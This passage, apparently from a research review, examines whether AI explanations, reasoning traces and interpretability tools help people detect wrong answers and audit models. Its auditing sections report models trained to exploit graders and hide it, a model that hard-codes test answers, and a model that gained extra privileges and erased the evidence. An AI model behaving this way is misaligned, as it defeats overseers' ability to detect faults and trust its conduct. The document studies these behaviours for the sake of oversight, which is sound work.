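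Explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, grew by 6.4 points, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases, so this improvement may be due to chance.

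Participants' ratings are clearer evidence that they could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Theta's justifications 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made them less curious. When Theta's answer was wrong, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, but only 28% did if it gave one.

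The danger is greater when people have no other information. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from facts in Wikipedia and had meant them to be deceptive. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation, and others saw ten passages from Wikipedia. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants judged a claim correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

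| Help | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

In the discrimination calculation, participants who judged 35% of claims correctly when the verdict was wrong count as having agreed with it 65% of the time. In three conditions participants never saw the verdict, so for them the last column measures how much more often they happened to agree with it when it was right than when it was wrong.

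When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse at judging claims than people who had no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, which suggests that they did not find the wrong ones suspicious.

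This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which rose from 59% without help to 74% when participants saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. Si and colleagues found the improvement significant, but someone who copied every verdict would have scored 78%. The experiment had no group that saw the verdict alone, so it can't show how much the explanation contributed.

### Reasoning traces

Many current models write a long chain of thought before answering, and some developers let users read it or a summary of it. Palod and colleagues tested whether this helps people judge the answers. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow a solution but probably not enough to find one. The researchers selected answers from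 DeepSeek-R1 so that half were right. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, another model's explanation, written afterwards, of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report. As before, d′ measures how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they accept answers more readily.

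| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

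In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who read the trace accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than those who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers no more often. They were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as participants who read arguments for and against, and the two groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers. These results fit poorly with the abstract's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against improve this ability.

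Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, it was highest among participants who saw only the answer (47.3%) and fell to 41.9% with the trace, although they also say that traces and explanations significantly increased it. They attribute the 47.3% to participants' limited knowledge, but that limitation applied equally to every group.

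The significance tests in the appendix compare every other condition with arguments for and against, and none compares the trace with the answer alone, so they don't settle the matter. Participants who saw only the answer had lower odds of judging correctly than those who saw arguments for and against (an odds ratio of 0.72, p = 0.032), and those who read a one-sided explanation had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (1.73, p = 0.017). The tests found no significant difference between the trace and arguments for and against, either in accuracy (1.01, p = 0.93) or in acceptance of wrong answers (1.40, p = 0.14). If arguments for and against do help people judge answers, the trace probably does too.

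Neither benefit is certain. Each condition produced only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If these judgments were independent, the 14.8-point advantage of the trace over the answer alone would have a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 34 points. The interval for arguments for and against is nearly the same. The appendix gives an interval from −2.6 to 17.0 points for their advantage in accuracy over the answer alone, even though that advantage was statistically significant in its regression. A study with several times as many participants could give a firmer answer.

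Participants' opinions of the traces suggest how reading one might help. After each judgment, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages imply the following acceptance rates for people who saw a trace:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace rated helpful (113 judgments) | 89% | 84% | 4 |
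| Trace rated unhelpful (87 judgments) | 53% | 22% | 30 |

Participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came almost entirely from traces they found unhelpful. Perhaps they doubted an answer when its trace was confused or rambling, but accepted it when the trace was clear, whether or not the answer was right. However, participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

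The ratings also show that readers can feel they understand a model's reasoning when they don't. Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards, after being told to say why the answer was correct, so it could match DeepSeek-R1's reasoning only by coincidence. Traces are often unfaithful too.

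### Arguments for and against

When readers see explanations for both sides of a claim instead of one persuasive explanation, they can't copy a verdict and have to decide which side is better. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing both sides raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims that ChatGPT got right. Both changes were significant.

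Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If w is the share of wrong verdicts, showing both sides raises overall accuracy only when

21w > 14(1 − w)

which means that w must exceed 40%. ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of these claims, so an ordinary explanation would have been the better choice. If accepting a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the left side becomes 105w and the threshold falls to about 12%. Both sides might therefore be worth showing to a doctor checking a dose but not to someone settling a bet. The calculation assumes that readers would behave the same way with a more or less accurate model.

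Participants mostly chose the side that seemed stronger or noticed that both sides led to the same conclusion. The method failed when the model invented a good argument for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. When arguing against it, ChatGPT correctly wrote that he ranked fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third and cited Wikipedia. A reader who didn't know the ranking had no way to choose between the two arguments.

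Palod and colleagues' participants saw the model's answer as well as arguments for and against it, so they could still follow the model if neither argument convinced them. That may be why they accepted right answers at least as often as with the answer alone. But a counterargument produced on demand may not point to a real error. In the paper's example, the case against a correct answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to divide by two. A careful reader may notice that the solution contains none of these mistakes, but a less careful one may become suspicious of the answer.

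Even the best results are modest. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and people accept its answers at the rates that Palod and colleagues measured. Of the answers they accept, 9.1% would be wrong if they saw only the answer, 7.4% if they read the trace and 7.1% if they read arguments for and against. They would also reject between a quarter and two fifths of the right answers. People would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be this accurate, so these figures show only the rough size of the effect.

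### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail to help people because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Showing how a system reasoned doesn't in itself do this. They also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

If a model writes that Aiko Tanaka was born in Brazil because her grandparents emigrated there, the reader still has to find out where she was born. A link to her birth record would make this much easier. The solution to a maze or a crossword, by contrast, is easy to check once someone has pointed it out.

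A rough calculation shows how an explanation can help or harm. Let q be the reader's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of accepting a wrong answer and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

qL > k

Suppose a wrong answer would waste an hour and the reader thinks there is a 10% chance of one. The expected loss is 6 minutes, so a 10-minute check isn't worthwhile, but a link that shortens the check to 2 minutes makes it so. If a fluent explanation then lowers the reader's estimate to 2% without making the answer any more likely to be right, the expected loss appears to drop to 1.2 minutes, and even the 2-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

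The results for sources fit this account fairly well. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when there was no explanation, links to sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0 points. This difference between right and wrong answers was significant. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Participants also clicked on sources slightly less often when they had an explanation, though this difference was not significant at the usual level.

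Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to check an answer, although the interface offered links for four of their eight questions. When participants did click, they spent about a minute longer on the question. They correctly judged 37.0% of wrong answers and 81.7% of right ones, compared with 24.2% and 74.8% when they had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

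Links can also persuade people who never open them. Participants were more confident in their final decision when Theta provided sources, even when its answer was wrong, and 29 of them said they had disagreed with Theta simply because it gave no sources. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A model that invents references, or cites pages that don't support its answer, could gain the same credibility without making its answers easier to check.

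A contradiction within an explanation is the easiest error to catch, because readers can find it without consulting another source. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. Participants accepted those three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations and about 73% for wrong answers without any explanation. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

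Si and colleagues found the same behaviour when they read participants' reasons for their decisions. Of the people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 41% had noticed that it contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight such inconsistencies. This would help less if models contradicted themselves less often but still made factual errors.

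A result from Si and colleagues is harder to fit into Fok and Weld's account. Among claims that ChatGPT had judged wrongly, participants who saw both Wikipedia passages and an explanation judged 43% correctly, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. Both groups had the same passages, so the explanation hadn't made checking any harder. It probably made checking seem less necessary, although with 16 people in each group the difference could be chance. An explanation may therefore need to make an answer easy to check in order to help, but that isn't enough.

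The account also has to explain why traces seemed to help in an experiment designed to prevent participants from verifying answers. On problems that participants said they could not solve, those who saw the trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. Following a solution may be easier than finding one, so participants may have been able to check individual steps, such as a piece of algebra, without being able to plan the whole solution. Or they may have reacted to signs of hesitation in the trace without verifying anything.

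Checking also takes users' time. Participants in Si and colleagues' study needed 2.5 minutes per claim with Wikipedia passages and one minute with ChatGPT's explanation, and their overall accuracy was almost the same (73% and 74%). Someone with 100 unimportant claims to check could reasonably prefer the explanation and save two and a half hours. Fok and Weld distinguish reliance that turns out well from reliance that follows a sensible strategy. This person's strategy may be sensible even though it leads to some errors, but only if the person has a fair idea of how often the model is wrong, and Theta's users did not have one.

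### Explanations that cite evidence

Crowdworkers answering questions for a few dollars have little reason to read carefully, and they may never use the same system again. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people with a stronger motive. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a human team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, and chose a final answer.

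The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random would have given 59.4%, and always choosing the better one 77.6%. Teams changed a right answer to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time and missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a right one. When the AI systems disagreed, teams became much better over the tournament at choosing the right one.

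These players had advantages that Theta's users lacked. They could discuss the answers, compare two AI systems and see how well each performed. They also had to commit to their own answer before they saw the others. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that forcing people to think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance. Gor and colleagues did not test teams without this step, so they can't say how much it helped.

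Teams seldom cited explanations as the reason for a decision. An experienced player watched the recordings and noted what teams mentioned when they revised an answer. They mentioned agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0%, an explanation in only 4.4%, and a confidence score in 2.2%. They may still have read explanations without mentioning them.

To find out which explanations people trusted, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each one, such as length, use of quotations and the quality of its reasoning as judged by a language model. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether the team chose it. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed that the system understood the question (76% accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%). The best predictors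 of the team's choice were more superficial: whether the explanation contained quotations (70%), and how closely its meaning and wording matched the question (66% and 63%).

The only feature near the top of both lists was whether the explanation based its answer on evidence, such as specific clues in the question. Explanations that cited such clues helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. This fits Fok and Weld's account, because players had the question in front of them and could check a cited clue at once. For example, one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI system used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so anyone who knows these numbers can work out that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The team kept its own answer,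 nitrogen.

Gor and colleagues say that their observational study can't establish causes. Systems that cite clues may also be better at answering questions, so players could have been responding to something other than the citations. To test the effect of evidence directly, researchers could show different teams the same AI answer but include the cited clues for only some of them. They would need to include wrong answers that cite real clues misleadingly, since quotations also made people trust ChatGPT when it was wrong.

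### Highlighting doubtful claims

All of these experiments used written reasons or sources. Very few experiments appear to have shown people a signal read from a model's activations and measured which factual answers they then accepted. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues complain more broadly that explanations, including those from sparse autoencoders, rarely influence how people work, and that researchers often generate them without using them.

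The closest evidence comes from experiments that highlight uncertainty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes one by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson in which 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. The researchers tried highlighting uncertain words in the model's advice, adding a permanent warning about relying on it, and having the model imply its answer without stating it. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but the measures generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, participants became more confident after poor decisions about whether to rely on the advice.

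Other results are mixed. Kim and colleagues report that several studies have highlighted uncertain passages or had models express doubt in words, and that only some of these methods helped people rely on answers appropriately. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues on an older kind of AI system. In that experiment, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People trusted high-confidence answers more, but they couldn't tell which answers were wrong among those with similar scores.

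Highlights based on a probe might do better because the probe could contain more information than readers can get from the text. If a probe flagged 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, a reader who rejected every flagged claim and accepted the rest would have a discrimination of 60 points. That is almost three times the best result in Palod and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. If the reader ignored half of the flags at random, discrimination would be 30 points. How readers respond to the flags therefore matters as much as the probe's accuracy, and measuring that response requires an experiment with people.

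Such an experiment would also have to test how readers treat claims without highlights. They might take a missing highlight as confirmation and stop checking, which would make them more likely to accept errors the probe missed than they would be without highlights. Highlights also show readers where to check but don't make checking easier. Adding links to sources could make it easier.

Researchers could give separate groups the same long answers with no highlights, highlights from a probe, highlights from a black-box measure of uncertainty, or the same number of highlights in random places. The random highlights are a control, because any highlight may make people more suspicious. If they reduced acceptance of false claims as much as the probe's highlights did, but also reduced acceptance of true ones, the probe's signal would add little for readers. Comparing the probe with the black-box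 measure would show whether the model's activations give readers anything that its outputs do not.

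## Do analyses of internals make audits more accurate?

An auditor judging a whole model rather than a single answer may need to decide whether the model answers from evidence or from a shortcut such as a surname, whether it withholds facts it represents internally, or whether a repair removed an error or only hid it. The auditor can err by missing a fault or by reporting one that doesn't exist.

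Researchers can test whether internal analysis improves auditors' verdicts by planting a fault in a model and comparing auditors who see its activations with auditors who can only question it. In most of these experiments, the fault has been a hidden aim, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and fewer have dealt with facts.

### Searching for planted behaviours

In an auditing game, investigators try to find out what a model's trainers have planted in it. In a 2025 game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it during training, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Four results are too few to show which tools matter, and people who already know the answer can't play again.

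Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of the behaviours concern facts: inventing citations about AI safety, and agreeing with users who are wrong. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess.

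The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | no | 53.2% |
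| Many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | no | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools relied on a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The five tools that use activations helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess. On these models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered average success by nearly four percentage points.

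In one case, a sparse autoencoder clearly helped the agent. The model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools each succeeded in 15 of 16.

A black-box tool also helped the agent identify the behaviour most closely related to factual reliability, the habit of agreeing with mistaken users. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of long test conversations that another program had held with the model. With these summaries, the agent identified the habit in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone.

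Good evidence did not always lead to a correct verdict. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty was counterproductive because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

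AuditBench can't show how often a tool leads auditors to flag a sound model as faulty, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Suppose an auditor examines ten faulty and ten sound models. If the auditor catches six of the faulty ones and wrongly flags one sound one, accuracy is 75%. If a new tool leads the auditor to catch eight faulty models but wrongly flag four sound ones, accuracy falls to 70%, although a test like AuditBench would show an improvement.

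In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared tools that analyze a model's internals with tools that don't. They tested them on models that use a secret while denying that they know it. For example, one model tailored its advice to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which analyze internals, consistently helped another model guess the secrets. Supplying the first words of the secretive model's reply, such as "My secret is:", worked better.

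### Describing activations in words

A newer tool did better on the model that Marks and colleagues built. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy turns an activation h into a written description z. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

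L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description therefore scores well if it preserves enough information to recover the original numbers. The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic, where the researchers work, describes the target as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation that causes dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI agents that could read the descriptions found this motivation more effectively than agents without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that, unlike in earlier work, the agents with descriptions could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is the best evidence that internal analysis can improve an audit, but it comes from a single model, and the same company developed both the model and the tool.

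The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

A good reconstruction score doesn't make the individual claims trustworthy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined a publicly released tool of this kind for Qwen 2.5 7B. The tool's descriptions allowed reconstruction well above chance, but the reconstruction depended on as few as about 2% of their specific claims. The score therefore gives almost no support to any other claim an auditor might quote as a finding.

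A description may also reflect only the text that the model is reading, as with the translators that Li and colleagues tested. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that give hints about a secret word but never write it, so the model writing the description can't copy the word from the text. It could still guess the word from the hints, as Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge for secret-word models.

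An auditor may learn little from even a correct description that a better reader couldn't infer from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of essay writers, the age of bloggers and the period of old books. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions could add less.

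### Facts that a model withholds

Results about hidden aims apply only partly to factual errors. A hidden aim affects many answers, so an auditor has many chances to notice it, whereas an error about someone's birthplace may affect only one. Researchers also plant aims through narrow extra training, which changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than models that developed faults in ordinary training.

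The most relevant test on facts uses models that nobody altered for the experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the information. The researchers had another AI model write 960 questions, and ran their tests on 90 of those that Qwen3 had answered least accurately. They also compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention.

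They first tried to get the models to reveal these facts. The smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts over ten answers to each question. Training it on general examples of honesty, unrelated to the censored topics, raised this to 73%. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt also worked well, as did having the model continue plain text instead of replying in a chat. In a separate investigation, a few sparse autoencoder features seemed informative, but most only reflected the words that activated them.

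The researchers then looked for ways to detect false answers. The simplest was to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether the answer was accurate. This method performed almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model used as an upper bound. Probes did worse than this method on the larger Qwen3 model and about as well on the smaller one, but they took less compute to run.

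The wording of the question mattered. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An auditor who relied only on that question would have been less accurate than one who guessed.

Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that a model answered sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely, which favours methods based on questioning. Probes might have a larger advantage if a model never reveals a fact. But neither approach can recover a fact that the model never learned, so an auditor has to compare the answer with an outside source to catch that kind of honest mistake.

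The experiment also suggests how to audit a repair. Censorship training changed what the models said but left much of the information in place, and the models stated it again after unrelated training. Training a model to stop naming Sydney as Australia's capital could likewise suppress the error without removing it. To check, an auditor could reword the question, ask for a plain-text continuation, and retest after a little unrelated training. If "Sydney" returns, the error was only suppressed, and the auditor can establish this without interpreting any activations. The auditor should also check whether the repair damaged related facts, such as the capitals of other countries.

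### Shortcuts and misleading cues

To decide whether a model relies on a shortcut, an auditor needs to know what would happen if the shortcut were unavailable. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether internal tools help to predict this. They began with unexpected behaviour that models showed on realistic prompts, including factual errors. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a computer program that contained this function:

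randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

With inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this error once in 30 attempts. The original names had caused the error, much as a surname can cause a model to get a birthplace wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments. They gave another AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would greatly change how often the behaviour occurred. The correct answer was "yes" if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved by at most 15. Opus predicted either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: sparse autoencoder features, written descriptions of activations, or a model trained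 to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, with predictors from three companies. The tools sometimes helped by revealing a relevant association, but at other times they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which offset the gains. They usually described both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour without connecting them. The written descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

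Bazzani and Mossing found similar limits when they used descriptions of activations to judge why a model had answered wrongly. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose a wrong answer, a judge read a description of the activation at the last square and decided whether the mark had influenced Qwen. Performance improved early in the training of the tool that wrote the descriptions but then stalled, and attempts to improve the method did not help. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the mark.

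Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictors change the prompt or the activations, because that would have revealed the answer. A real auditor does not have this restriction. An auditor who suspects that a model guesses birthplaces from surnames can change the surname, ask again 30 times and count the answers. A complete automated investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2. Internal tools could still help auditors choose which shortcuts to test, but the experiment did not measure whether they do.

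Internal analysis looks more promising when a model invents something despite having information that shows it is invented. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records". Because the test included only invented results, it measures how many of them the method catches, but not how often it flags honest work. An auditor with the tool's log could also see that the tool had failed, so the descriptions would be most useful where no such record exists.

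### Internal analysis before a release

Developers already use these tools before releasing models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe part of Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had inferred, from slight evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the investigators changed a mention of vodka in one prompt to champagne. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it.

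This led the investigators to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The case is persuasive because the data independently confirmed the hypothesis and gave Anthropic a specific error to correct. But it is a single case with no comparison group, and a second team searching the training data for mismatched languages might have found the problem just as quickly.

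The tools can also help auditors judge their own tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an audit based only on its answers will be too favourable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested but did not say so. These signs were more common in test conversations than in real use, and became less common after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Anthropic reports them in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Nobody can check directly whether the model held the suspicion, so these findings rely on the measurements changing in the expected direction.

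Bazzani and Mossing mention two later uses at Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor its answer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence, which the descriptions characterised as an attempt to avoid detection. Because these findings are about the models' conduct, they are weak evidence that an auditor could use the same tools to measure how often a model gets dates or birthplaces wrong, which a test with known answers measures directly.

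### Explanations required by law

Legal duties to explain AI systems mostly concern information that people can use. Articles 13 and 86 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, impose such duties without requiring an account of activations or circuits. The Act was adopted in 2024, applies in stages, and places its main duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. Article 86 lets people significantly affected by certain decisions ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

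American credit law comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant the specific principal reasons. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would therefore break the rule, although the applicant couldn't easily discover this.

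Such explanations can help people contest decisions, but an organisation can supply them without anyone becoming better at finding errors. If a bank attached a clear explanation to every decision, its staff might approve wrong decisions more readily, as readers did when given ChatGPT's explanations. Detailed reports on a model's internals could have the same effect on officials. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. In the medical study of missed emergencies, researchers found no dependable way to correct a model's errors, even when the model had thousands of named concepts.

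Regulators could ask for evidence that an explanation helps people detect mistakes. A bank might give its reviewers a mixture of correct and incorrect decisions, with and without explanations, and report how many of each they approved. A company offering an auditing tool could run the same kind of test with faulty and sound models. These tests would cost more than writing explanations, and the planted errors might differ from real ones. But they would reveal when an explanation only made people more trusting, which regulators could not learn by requiring only that explanations be clear.

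### What outside auditors can see

Independent auditors often can't analyze a model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release. Orgad and colleagues write that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, but the powerful models that motivate much of the research are often proprietary.

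An auditor may need more than a model's weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that an auditor is likely to receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, but a tool that describes activations is trained on one specific model. Training a new tool for each copy would cost more than the audit. Other methods require the developer's help from the start. Dingeto proposes training a model so that chosen information stays easy for probes to read. With this extra training, an independent probe was better at separating a describing tool's true claims from its false ones (AUROC 0.96, versus 0.82 without it). However, an outside auditor can't add this training to a finished model.

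A developer could keep the weights private and run the auditor's analyses itself. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had analysed the same model it planned to release and had reported every result. The auditor could partly check this by asking the developer to use the analyses to predict how the model will answer certain questions, and then asking the model those questions.

On current evidence, auditors with limited bargaining power should first ask for more flexible ways to question a model. The most successful black-box tools in AuditBench had to write the start of the model's reply, make the model write the user's message, or remove the chat format, and many commercial services don't allow all three. Auditors should next ask for permission to fine-tune a private copy, since fine-tuning extracted the most facts from the smaller censored Qwen3 model. Access to activations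 would be most useful when repeated questioning leaves a specific doubt, such as whether the model recognised the audit as a test.
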